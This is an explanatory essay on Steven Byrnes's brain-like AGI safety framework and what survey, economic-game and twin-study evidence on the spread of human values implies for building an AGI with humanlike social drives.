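# How much human values vary, and what that means for building one brain-like AGI

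## What is brain-like AGI, and why does human variety matter to it?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn, and come to want things, by principles similar to those of the human brain. AGI here means software that can work through unfamiliar problems and complete long projects without constant human intervention, much as people do when they build a company from nothing. The fullest account of the idea comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In his fifteen-part series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he asks how anyone could use such a system safely and concludes that nobody yet knows. He expects brain-like AGI to come but does not look forward to it.

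Brain-like AGI would work on the same general principles as the brain. Researchers could learn those principles by studying the brain or discover them independently, and neither route involves copying a particular person's brain neuron by neuron.

Human values vary widely, which weakens one reason some people find brain-like AGI reassuring: they expect a humanlike machine to have recognisably human, and so predictable, values. How much this variety should worry anyone depends on where values come from, and Byrnes has a specific proposal about that.

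### Two subsystems

Byrnes separates the parts of the brain that are useful from the start from those that must learn something first, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second part of the series, he argues that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. At first these regions emit signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and they become useful as experience adjusts them. He compares them to a neural network that starts from random weights and to a blank flash drive, which has nothing to read until somebody writes to it.

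Learning from scratch differs from the blank slate because the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area changes. According to Byrnes, the genome does not supply the content.

The remaining tenth, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth. In *Two subsystems*, the third part of the series, Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem and compares it to the code in tax software, which is full of rules for particular cases. For example, cold skin produces goosebumps. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the mouse run, so the mouse doesn't have to learn to flee by trial and error, which it would rarely survive.

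The Steering Subsystem also issues rewards, which are signals that mark what is happening as good or bad and so change what the Learning Subsystem does next time. The reward function is the rule that determines these signals, and its components, such as hunger, pain, and pleasure in a friend's happiness, are the innate drives. The Steering Subsystem gets its name because its rewards steer what the Learning Subsystem learns. A squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the two animals learn very different things because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social standing, among much else. Similarly, one learning algorithm can become strong at chess or at Go, depending on the reward signal and the data that programmers feed it.

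A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, and its programmers could put any drives they liked in it. Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three groups: those a system probably needs to become intelligent at all, such as curiosity; other human drives, including the social ones; and drives no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account. He expects developers, left to themselves, to combine the bare minimum from the first group with drives they invent, because an AGI does not need compassion to be clever and nobody yet knows how to write compassion in code. "Brain-like" therefore describes how a system learns, not what it wants, and giving it humanlike wants would take deliberate work.

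This picture of the brain is Byrnes's synthesis, and parts of it are contested. The two-part division is not new; Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build AI on ideas from neuroscience, describe a similar one. The claim that the whole cortex starts out useless is more disputed. Byrnes expects psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to disagree with it, because they hold that evolution gave the mind specialised modules. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as an ally, and he suspects that most neuroscientists have never considered the question.

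Adam Marblestone has argued since 2016 that the brain trains itself on many specialised signals of its own. He wrote a sympathetic account of the theory for the magazine Asterisk, but still judged the theory "far from validated in its details". The evidence he cites for it includes 2023 work by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. The finding is weaker evidence about the cortex, because a cortex with plenty of inborn content could exist alongside an equally complicated hypothalamus.

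We can address the question of human variety without accepting the full theory, as long as we accept that inborn drives strongly influence what a person comes to want and that experience supplies most of the particular things they want. Someone who believes in evolved modules could accept both claims.

### How a reward becomes a lasting want

Byrnes uses a slice of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cake, to explain how a reward leads to a goal. Long before someone first tastes the cake, their Learning Subsystem has built a model of the world, which includes shops, birthdays, relatives and the person themselves. When they eat a slice, circuits in the Steering Subsystem respond to the taste with a reward. A learning process that Byrnes calls credit assignment then attaches this reward to something in the world-model, in this case the concept of that cake.

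From then on, thoughts that involve the cake carry what he calls valence, a signal that roughly tracks how likely the good thing now seems. The brain tends to keep thoughts with high valence and drop those with low valence. So when a birthday approaches, the idea of mentioning the cake to one's family beats the idea of saying nothing, because mentioning it makes the cake more likely. Two years after eating their only slice, this person still wants the cake and is making plans to get it. The cake is a learned concept, and the hypothalamus has no circuit for it. A neighbour with the same sweet tooth who has never come across the cake does not want it.

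Moral and social wants need one more step, because the body has no equivalent of a taste bud for a friend's good mood. Byrnes proposes a set of circuits, probably in the striatum, that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict, from what the person is thinking, something the Steering Subsystem is about to do, such as produce tears or goosebumps. These predictions let inborn reactions respond to learned ideas. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed of a mistake made in front of a scientist one admires, even though nothing in the brainstem represents "scientist" or "admiration". He adds that the biology remains sketchy, and that testing the idea properly would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

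### Four social drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes uses "social instincts" to mean the innate reactions and drives that give rise to compassion, friendship, love, spite and a sense of fairness. They are a subset of all innate drives, which *Social drives 1* (2025) numbers in the dozens. His account relies mostly on four social drives, which he defines together in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

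| Drive | What brings the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Thinking that a friend feels pleasure (a friend's distress brings a negative reward) | Your sister gets the job she wanted, and you are cheerful all afternoon |
| Approval Reward | Thinking that a friend, or someone you admire, feels good about you in particular | A teacher you look up to praises your essay |
| Schadenfreude Reward | Thinking that an enemy is suffering | A boss who bullied you loses his own job, and the news makes your day |
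| Provocation Reward | Thinking that an enemy feels bad about you in particular | A football fan taunts the rival supporters until they shout back, and enjoys the shouting |

In the table, Schadenfreude Reward is Sympathy Reward with its sign flipped for enemies, and Provocation Reward is Approval Reward with the same flip. If Byrnes is right, warmth and spite come from closely related mechanisms, and which one a person feels toward someone depends heavily on whether their brain treats that someone as a friend or an enemy.

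Byrnes says he finds the effects of Approval Reward even harder to think through than those of Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward begins as a wish for friends and idols to think well of you, and develops into pride and a self-image, which lead people to keep to standards when nobody is watching. It also produces status-seeking. What a person is proud of depends on the people around them. Byrnes gives the example of someone who takes pride in an encyclopaedic knowledge of Disney princesses because the cool older children at school cared about them. If the older children cared about honesty at one school and fighting at another, two children with the same Approval Reward could grow up proud of very different things.

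Drives can also be weak or absent. Byrnes points to "high-functioning sociopaths", callous people who have no trouble with science, language and long-range planning. He writes that they can correctly answer quiz questions about honour and justice but are not moved by the answers. Part of his evidence is that he has known a couple of such people well, which is weak support. But the observation matters to his case because it suggests that general intelligence can develop without the usual social instincts.

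Researchers disagree about whether kindness needs a drive of its own. Beren Millidge, another researcher who connects neuroscience to AI safety, argued in 2023 that empathy arises from ordinary reward learning and that evolution did not have to add it specially. Roughly, a brain that has learned to feel bad about its own injuries will also feel somewhat bad when it sees somebody else's. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations are not very alike, and that brains can attach quite different feelings even to things that do resemble each other. For example, many people like feta but dislike tofu. If Millidge is right, a brain-like AGI might develop some empathy without anyone designing it in, whereas on Byrnes's view somebody would have to write it into the reward function.

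### Instincts plus experience

Byrnes summarizes his proposal for AGI in a formula he calls somewhat oversimplified, in which appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience produce an AGI with prosocial goals and values. Without the word "appropriate", the formula describes people, whose innate social instincts and life experience produce their goals and values, good or bad.

The plus sign slightly simplifies the formula, since the two terms interact. A child's drives affect which classmates the child admires, and those classmates then shape the child's tastes and principles. Both terms also differ from person to person. For a machine, programmers would write the instincts and choose the early experience, but the machine would then keep learning from a world they do not control.

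Byrnes calls an AGI built on this formula a social-instinct AGI. Its developers would work out how the human social drives operate, edit them (Byrnes would leave out Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward), install the edited drives and arrange a suitable upbringing. They would not know exactly which goals the system had formed, and their confidence would come from knowing the process that formed those goals.

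The alternative he describes is a "controlled" AGI. Its developers start with a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or doing whatever a supervisor asks, and shape the system until it has that goal. Their confidence in the system would come from knowing what it is trying to do. Developers could mix the two approaches, and Byrnes thinks researchers should pursue both, because nobody knows whether either will work.

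Whole brain emulation, by contrast, is a computer simulation of one particular person's scanned brain. If it worked, it would keep that person's memories and settled character, and anyone worried about its values could start by asking people who knew the original. A social-instinct AGI would have humanlike drives but no such history. Human variety therefore matters more for social-instinct AGI than for the other two, because its safety case relies on a process that has already produced every kind of person.

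### One draw from a wide distribution

Height is a convenient trait for defining a few statistical terms that make the problem easier to state. Suppose that the men of some country average 175 centimetres. The distribution of their heights is how many men there are at each height. The median is the height of the man in the middle if they all line up by height. The tails are the rare heights at either end. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the heights are; suppose it is 7 centimetres here. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the median equals the average, and about 68 per cent of the men are within one SD of it, between 168 and 182 centimetres. About 95 per cent are within two SDs, between 161 and 189. About one man in 740 is taller than 196, which is three SDs above the average.

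A draw is one result from a process that could have given others. The next boy born in that country is a draw. Someone who knows the distribution of heights can rule out his growing to four metres and estimate the odds of other heights, but can't say exactly how tall he will be.

There is no simple way to measure values, and people differ in many ways at once, but the same reasoning applies. Some people with ordinary human brains have risked their lives to hide strangers from murderers, while others have tortured prisoners and gone home to dinner. So knowing that a new mind works the way ours do tells us little about what it will value.

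Knowing how much human values vary surely tells the builders of a brain-like AGI something, as knowing the distribution of heights tells you something about one person's height. Byrnes starts his search for a solution from the idea that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably can too. This suggests that some minds in the human distribution could produce good outcomes, but it leaves open how much of the distribution is good enough and where a single draw would land. It also assumes that an engineered mind would be a draw from the human distribution.

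No brain-like AGI exists, though Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one will arrive in 5 to 25 years, possibly earlier or later. For now, the evidence has to come from humans, animals, existing AI systems and argument. Animals allow experiments that no one could run on people. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive a lonely mouse to seek company. Existing AI systems show what happens when engineers choose the reward, although today's language models learn very differently from the AGI Byrnes has in mind. Only people provide direct evidence of what human drives lead to over whole lifetimes, but they all had human bodies and grew up at human speed, and a brain-like AGI probably would not.

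## How widely do people's values differ?

Researchers study values by asking people what matters to them, offering them choices, or looking at what they have already done. Questionnaires describe people with typical values fairly well but describe those with extreme values badly, partly because such people are rare and partly because a cruel person can give the same answers as a kind one.

### A ranking that most countries share

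The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats a value as a desirable goal that guides a person across many situations. His questionnaire lists 56 or 57 such goals, including wealth, honesty, an exciting life and a world at peace. People rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz sorts 45 of the goals into ten types, and a person's score for a type is their average rating of the goals in it.

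In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compiled value ratings from 63 countries, covering adults in 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 and about 19,000 students in 54. The adults matter most, because teachers and students everywhere have more schooling than their neighbours. The table gives the adults' averages.

| Type of value | What it covers | Average rating |
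|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often meets | 4.72 |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | 4.42 |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | 4.42 |
| Security | Safety and stability, at home and in society | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break social norms | 4.19 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 3.85 |
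| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 2.85 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2.35 |

Before averaging, Schwartz and Bardi shifted each sample's ratings so that they centred on 4, which removes the effect of a nation giving high marks to everything. The table therefore shows the relative importance people give to each type of value, not how much they care overall. A country whose people care strongly about their values would look the same as one whose people care only mildly, if both ranked the ten types alike.

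To measure how much countries agree, the two psychologists correlated each country's ten averages with the averages of all the other countries. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the 13 adult samples, the median correlation was 0.92 and the lowest was Chile's, at 0.80. The medians for the teacher and student samples were 0.90 and 0.91. Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets of averages.

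To check whether the choice of goals had produced this pattern, they randomly split the list in half twenty times and compared the rankings from the two halves. The rankings correlated at 0.82 on average, which suggests that a different list would give a similar order.

The main exception is sub-Saharan Africa. In every black African sample of teachers or students, the average person put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Ugandan students matched the worldwide pattern least, with a correlation of 0.57. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first. The African respondents grew up in households of more than ten people on average, and Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that such large households need obedience to rules more than independent thinking. Poor measurement may also explain some of the gap. Rating abstract words on a nine-point scale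 is an odd task, and in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not separate all ten types of value from one another.

The shared ranking of values appears early in life. In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand answered a picture-based survey. Their answers gave much the same ranking as those of adults.

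This finding also holds across different questionnaires. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared results from three: Schwartz's own, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries; a second values questionnaire, with 42,359 people representing 19 European countries; and the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, with 84,887 people representing 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values. Conformity was the only type of value that looked like a good marker of a particular culture. They also ruled out two other explanations for the consensus: that people rate themselves against their neighbours and so hide real national differences, and that nations use rating scales differently.

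### What a shared average can hide

People nearly everywhere rank kindness near the top of their values and domination at the bottom. But the correlations compare national averages, and averaging a few hundred people cancels out most of the differences between them. The agreement between countries therefore doesn't show that an individual humanlike mind would be predictable.

National averages can hide differences between people in the same country. In the adult samples, benevolence scores an average of 2.37 points higher than power. Suppose, for illustration, that this gap varies from person to person along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 6 per cent of people would then rank power above benevolence. If the same were true in every country, the national averages would agree perfectly, even though 6 per cent of people in each country disagreed with the average ranking.

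Benevolence here covers people one often meets, so a person can sincerely put it first and still treat strangers badly. Concern for strangers falls under universalism. Schwartz and Bardi found a gap between the two in seven samples of American students from five universities. The students ranked benevolence first, as students elsewhere do, and rated it slightly above the worldwide student average. But they ranked universalism seventh out of ten value types, while students worldwide ranked it third. Their average rating for universalism was 1.7 standard deviations below the norm, measured against the spread of national averages. They rated achievement 1.7 standard deviations above the norm and hedonism 1.1 above.

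Groups with nearly identical value rankings can still differ in ways that matter. The worldwide averages for teachers and students correlate at 0.93, but students rate pleasure 0.41 points higher and excitement 0.51 points higher, while teachers give more weight to tradition and security. Age and occupation could both be responsible.

### Most of the spread lies within countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports individual answers to twelve questions that the researchers added to the 2012 Gallup World Poll. The respondents were 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold about 90 per cent of the world's population. Gallup typically surveyed 1,000 people per country, a random sample chosen to represent the country. It translated the questions into each local language and back again, and scaled the sums of money to local incomes.

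The questions measure six traits that economists call preferences. Three directly concern other people's welfare: altruism, returning favours (positive reciprocity) and taking revenge (negative reciprocity). Falk and colleagues rescaled each measure to have a world average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then split the variation among individuals into variation between countries and variation within them.

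| Preference | What people answered | Share of the variation that lies between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Would you take money today or more in 12 months? How willing are you to wait? | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected €1,000 would you donate? How willing are you to give to good causes? | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | What gift would you give a stranger who helped you when you were lost? How willing are you to return a favour? | 12.0% |
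| Risk taking | Would you take a sure sum or an even chance of a larger one? How willing are you to take risks? | 9.0% |
| Trust | Do other people have only the best intentions? | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | How willing are you to take revenge, even at a cost, or to punish unfairness to yourself or to others? | 7.0% |

Nationality accounts for at most about 13 or 14 per cent of the differences between people's values, and for 7 per cent of the differences in their views on revenge and punishment.

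If 12.3 per cent of the variance in altruism lies between countries, 87.7 per cent lies within them. The square root of 0.877 is about 0.94, so two strangers from the same country typically differ in altruism by about 94 per cent as much as two strangers picked from anywhere in the world. Knowing someone's country therefore barely helps predict how altruistic they are.

The gap between the highest and lowest country averages is at least one standard deviation for every preference, and about 80 per cent of country pairs differ by more than chance would readily explain. But if two countries are one standard deviation apart in altruism and scores follow bell curves, a random person from the more altruistic country will be more altruistic than a random person from the other only a little over three times in four.

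Survey noise inflates the variation within countries, because errors from misread questions, hurried answers or bad moods mostly cancel in a national average but not in one person's score. If only 60 per cent of the measured variation in altruism were real, the between-country share would rise from 12.3 to about 20 per cent, which still leaves four fifths of the real variation within countries. Bad translations and national habits in answering surveys would have the opposite effect, by creating false differences between countries.

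Some of the variation within countries follows age, sex and ability. Women gave more prosocial answers than men on average. People who thought themselves good at mathematics scored higher on the social preferences, patience and risk taking. This doesn't show that a cleverer mind will be kinder. Ability was measured by how strongly people agreed with the statement "I am good at math", which also picks up confidence, and a general tendency across thousands of people can hold even if some clever people have no kindness at all.

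Countries that score high on altruism also tend to score high on returning favours, with a correlation of 0.71. But altruism and revenge correlate at only −0.13, which Falk and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. A country can evidently be both generous and vengeful, so a single scale from good to bad does not fit the country averages. Individuals could follow a different pattern.

The idea of a median person is also harder to apply when people are measured on several scales at once. If the six preferences were independent and normally distributed, about 10 per cent of people would be within one standard deviation of the average on all six (0.68 to the sixth power). The preferences are somewhat correlated, so the true share is higher. Still, fairly few people are close to average on every trait, and the share falls as more traits are added.

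### Some questions divide countries more than others

Countries differ more on questions about particular ways of living than on general dispositions such as altruism and patience. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated how much of the variation in answers to each of 243 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey lies between countries. They used answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries.

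Country of residence accounts for an average of 31 per cent of the variation in views on sexuality, 26 per cent on religion, 17 per cent each on corruption and migration, and 9 per cent on science and technology. Views on the importance of family hardly vary between countries. No question reached 50 per cent, so even where countries differ most, views vary more within countries than between them.

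This helps explain why people can agree in Schwartz's surveys despite the fierce moral disputes in the news. Two people can both rate honesty, loyalty and the welfare of their friends as supremely important and disagree completely about whom one may marry or what God requires. Predicting a mind's conduct from its abstract values would therefore require knowing how it applies them. The pollsters also chose which questions to ask, so an average over all 243 would depend as much on their choices as on what people value.

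### What people do when it costs them something

Two kinds of evidence suggest that ratings and hypothetical donations are informative, even though people lose nothing by giving a rating or by saying they would give away €300 of an imaginary €1,000.

Falk and colleagues chose their questions by running experiments before the world survey. They had people make choices for real money, tried out many wordings on the same people, and kept the combination that best predicted the choices. In the world survey, people with higher scores for social preferences were also more likely to report giving to charity, volunteering, and helping strangers in almost all the countries, though these behaviors were also self-reported.

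Schwartz and Bardi list earlier work that linked Schwartz's value ratings to voting, delinquency, choice of career, and whether people cooperate or compete. In Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves in a good light did not rate values higher. The links to behavior show that values and conduct are related across many people, but not that any one person lives up to the ratings they give.

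Economists have studied differences in people's values with simple games played for cash. In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one player some money and lets that player pass any amount of it to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player keeps everything. Typically, many players keep everything, others split the money evenly, and a few give it all away. Because the results don't form a bell curve, the average gift describes rather few of the players.

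In a public-goods game, players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who puts in one euro gets back 40 cents of the resulting €1.60. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. In one version, players state in advance what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, which lets the experimenter separate their preferences from their expectations about the others.

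The most common pattern in that version is conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more when others do. A minority, called free riders, contribute nothing regardless of what others do. Conditional cooperators make it harder to infer values from behavior, because the same person looks generous among generous partners but soon looks selfish among free riders, even though what they want has not changed.

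The games also have limits. The sums are usually small, the players are often students, and they know a researcher will see the results. What someone does with five euros in a laboratory might not predict whether they would give away a month's salary or run into a burning house to save someone. The games measure modest generosity between people who have no history with each other, so they leave out most of what people love and hate.

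### Why the tails are hard to count

Ordinary surveys include few extreme people. If one person in 10,000 has some trait, a sample of 1,000 will usually include nobody with it, and even a sample of 80,000 will include only about eight. Mistaken and joke answers could easily outnumber theirs. These surveys also tend to miss people in prison, which matters a lot when the trait is violence.

Another problem is that people may not answer honestly. Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness, lack of guilt and, in many definitions, antisocial behaviour. A psychopathic person may know which answer sounds decent, as Byrnes observes of the callous people he has known. Assessors in prisons and clinics therefore usually interview the person and check the answers against official records. This is expensive, so researchers who study the general public often use questionnaires, which tend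 to produce higher estimates of how common psychopathy is.

Part of the disagreement is about what "psychopath" means. A test that gives heavy weight to crime will identify fewer psychopaths among law-abiding office workers than one that focuses on charm, boldness and coldness. The number also depends on the cut-off. If callousness follows a bell curve and the label applies to anyone more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3 per cent of people qualify. Raising the cut-off to two and a half standard deviations reduces that to 0.6 per cent, a drop of almost three quarters without any change in people's characters.

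A callous person may hurt others because he doesn't care about their pain, but a sadist hurts them because he enjoys it. Researchers can test for mild sadism by letting volunteers choose between a harmful act and some other unpleasant task, or by seeing whether they will work for the chance to hurt someone who has done nothing to them. Some volunteers choose the harm, but it is much less clear how well such choices predict serious cruelty outside the laboratory.

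Researchers can also count people's actions instead of measuring their traits. A small minority of people commit most violent crime, and the majority are never convicted of any. At the other end, a few people each year donate a kidney to a stranger, accepting surgery, weeks of recovery and a small risk of death.

Court and hospital records have an advantage over surveys because they do not depend on what people claim about themselves, but they still mix values with circumstances. A violent man may stop appearing in the records because he has grown old or given up drinking, even if his character has barely changed, and police do not catch everyone. A would-be kidney donor may fail the medical examination or live in a country that does not allow the operation. The records also miss legal harm, such as an official signing deportation orders, and private kindness, such as caring for a disabled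 brother for thirty years.

### Separate types or the ends of a scale?

It matters whether the people in the tails are a different kind of person or just have more or less of something everybody has. Blood groups are types, because a person either has group A or doesn't, whereas height is a continuum and we choose where "tall" begins.

Psychologists use a set of methods called taxometrics to tell the two cases apart. Suppose that psychopaths are a separate type, and consider two of their features, callousness and habitual lying. Suppose also that among psychopaths alone the two features are unrelated, and that the same is true among everyone else. In a mixed group, callousness and lying will still go together, because psychopaths have more of both. If *p* is the share of psychopaths in the group, and the two types differ on average by *D*₁ in callousness and *D*₂ in lying, the covariance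 of the two features (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) is

*p*(1 − *p*)*D*₁*D*₂.

This is zero when the group contains only one type, and largest when *p* is one half.

The researcher now sorts people by another feature, such as lack of guilt, divides them into slices and calculates the covariance within each slice. If psychopaths are a distinct type, the slices at the guilt-ridden end contain almost no psychopaths and those at the remorseless end contain almost no one else. The covariance is then near zero at both ends and peaks somewhere between, where the two types are about equally common. If psychopathy is a continuum, there is no boundary between types, so there should be no such peak. However, lopsided scores can produce something like a peak near the high end even when no separate type exists.

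In the 1990s, tests of this kind on offenders seemed to show that psychopaths were a separate type. Most later analyses have supported a continuum instead. That would make the psychopath in a prison study an extreme case of a coldness that many people have in small amounts. Some degrees of it may still be more dangerous than others, just as a body temperature of 41 degrees is more dangerous than one of 37.

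If kindness and callousness lie on a continuum, a small shift in the average has a large effect on the number of people at the extremes. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations more callous than average. If everyone became half a standard deviation more callous, most people would hardly notice the change in their neighbours, but about one person in 160 would now be past that original threshold, more than four times as many as before.

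The exact multiple depends on assuming a bell curve, and nobody has good evidence that human callousness follows one so far from the middle. The games with real money give reason for doubt, since their results bunch at particular choices instead of thinning out smoothly on both sides. If the true curve has fatter tails, very cruel and very kind people are more common than we would expect from the survey averages and standard deviations.

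## How much of the difference comes from genes, upbringing and chance?

People's values can differ because of their genes, the circumstances they grew up in, or chance events too small to trace. Researchers estimate how much each cause contributes mainly by comparing twins. For personality, they estimate that genes account for between about a fifth and about a half of the differences between people. Which ordinary home people grew up in seems to explain little of the difference between adults, and much of the remainder has no known systematic cause.

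Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with genetic differences. *Heritability* (Byrnes, 2025) explains the idea by imagining that everybody in the world had the same DNA. Eye colour would then vary much less than it does now, height somewhat less, and native language just as much, so heritability is high for eye colour, medium for height and zero for language. A trait can have low heritability even though genes produce it. Genes build arms, but nearly everyone has two and accidents probably explain most of the exceptions, so the heritability of arm number is low.

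Heritability also depends on the population. Where many children go hungry, hunger adds differences in height that genes do not explain, so the heritability of height is lower.

### How twins separate the causes

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have almost exactly the same genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, the obvious explanation is their greater genetic similarity.

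The standard model divides the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. A is the genetic share. C, the shared environment, is whatever else makes children of one family alike, such as their parents' rules or income. E, the non-shared environment, is everything that makes them differ despite their common home and genes, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common. Fraternal twins have half of A and all of C in common. The correlations between twins should therefore be:

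*r*(identical) = A + C

*r*(fraternal) = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½A, which gives the three shares:

A = 2 × [*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)]

C = 2 × *r*(fraternal) − *r*(identical)

E = 1 − *r*(identical)

Conduct disorder is the diagnosis for children who persistently fight, bully, steal or lie. On measures of it, identical twins correlate at about 0.66 and fraternal twins at about 0.41. Doubling the difference of 0.25 puts the genetic share at 50 per cent. Doubling the fraternal correlation and subtracting the identical one gives 16 per cent for the shared environment. The other 34 per cent is E, the non-shared environment, which includes chance and measurement error.

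Those correlations come from *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), which combined nearly every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits in 2,748 publications. The table applies the same three equations to some of the paper's averages.

| Traits | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes (A) | Shared environment (C) | Everything else (E) |
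|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 48% | about 0 | 53% |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 16% | 33% | 51% |

In social values, unlike in personality, fraternal twins are almost as alike as identical twins, which suggests that home and community matter more than genes. But few studies had measured such values, and uncertainty in the correlations for the two kinds of twins gives the genetic share a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent.

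Averaging the heritabilities that the original studies reported, instead of starting from the twin correlations, gives 49 per cent for all traits, with 17 per cent for shared environment (C). Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to how researchers choose models. When a study's correlations imply a negative C, which is impossible for a share, researchers switch to a model that sets C to zero. Published estimates therefore include positive errors in C but not negative ones, which raises average C and lowers average heritability.

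About a third of the studies used American twins, while 5 per cent used twins from Asia, 0.5 per cent from South America and 0.2 per cent from Africa. The percentages in the table therefore mostly describe rich countries, where few children grow up in extreme hardship.

### Rule-breaking and coldness

Antisocial behaviour is the only part of the cruel tail that twin researchers have studied heavily. Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior*, pooled 51 twin and adoption studies. They attributed 32 per cent of the variation to genes whose effects simply add up, 9 per cent to genes whose effects depend on one another, 16 per cent to the shared environment and 43 per cent to everything else. According to a 2024 adoption study, *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage*, later research gives similar figures, about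 50 per cent genetic and 20 per cent shared environment, and family environment matters more for antisocial behaviour than for other behavioural traits.

The balance shifts with age and with what researchers count as antisocial. Heritability was higher in childhood than in adolescence or adulthood, according to a summary of the same meta-analysis in *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour*. Rhee and Waldman found no significant difference between the sexes, but *Etiology of Pervasive Versus Situational Antisocial Behaviors*, a study of preadolescent twins, found that genes explained most of the variation among boys who behaved badly in every setting, while the shared environment explained most of it among such girls. *Associations between conduct problems in childhood and adverse outcomes in emerging adulthood*, which studied a national sample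 of Swedish twins, found that the shared environment tended to contribute more to the link between childhood misconduct and later violent crime, whereas genes contributed most to the link with later depression and anxiety.

Callousness seems to depend less on the home than rule-breaking does. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* summarises earlier twin research, which found that genes have a moderate to high influence on psychopathic traits among adolescents and adults, while the shared environment has little or none. Results for children are more mixed. One study of seven-year-olds estimated the heritability of callous and unemotional traits at 67 per cent. In another, of children aged nine and ten, genes explained 64 per cent of the variation in the emotional and interpersonal side of psychopathy among boys and 49 per cent among girls.

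The figure for seven-year-olds measures something slightly different from the others. The researchers selected twins with extreme scores and looked at how far their co-twins' scores fell back toward the average. If identical co-twins stay near the extreme and fraternal ones fall back much further, genes help explain why the group's scores are extreme.

The contrast between coldness and crime fits Byrnes's picture of inborn drives and learned wants. A weak Sympathy Reward could leave two children equally indifferent to other people's pain, while the street they live on influences whether either joins a gang. These studies don't confirm that picture, though, because none of them measured a drive directly.

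Some critics reject the genetic conclusion altogether. *Genetics and Antisocial Behavior*, a commentary on Rhee and Waldman's meta-analysis, argues that environmental differences confound twin and adoption studies. Pooling 51 studies can't remove a flaw they all share, so the dispute depends on whether the method's assumptions hold.

### What the twin method assumes

The most disputed assumption in twin studies is that identical twins don't grow up in more similar environments than fraternal twins just because they are identical. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike because they look alike, twin studies will count the resulting similarity as genetic.

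Similar treatment does not always break the assumption. Byrnes imagines that some children are born strong-willed, that this provokes stricter parenting, and that the strictness makes them anxious decades later. Identical twins would then get more similar parenting than fraternal twins, but only because they behave more alike. The effect on anxiety counts as heritability by definition, because the differences in anxiety go with differences in genes.

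Researchers can test the assumption by studying twins whose parents are wrong about whether they are identical or fraternal. If treatment explained the results, identical twins whose parents believe they are fraternal should be less alike than other identical twins. Such tests generally support the assumption. Eric Turkheimer, a leading behaviour geneticist whose book Byrnes draws on, finds the assumption reasonable but advises people not to obsess over the second decimal place.

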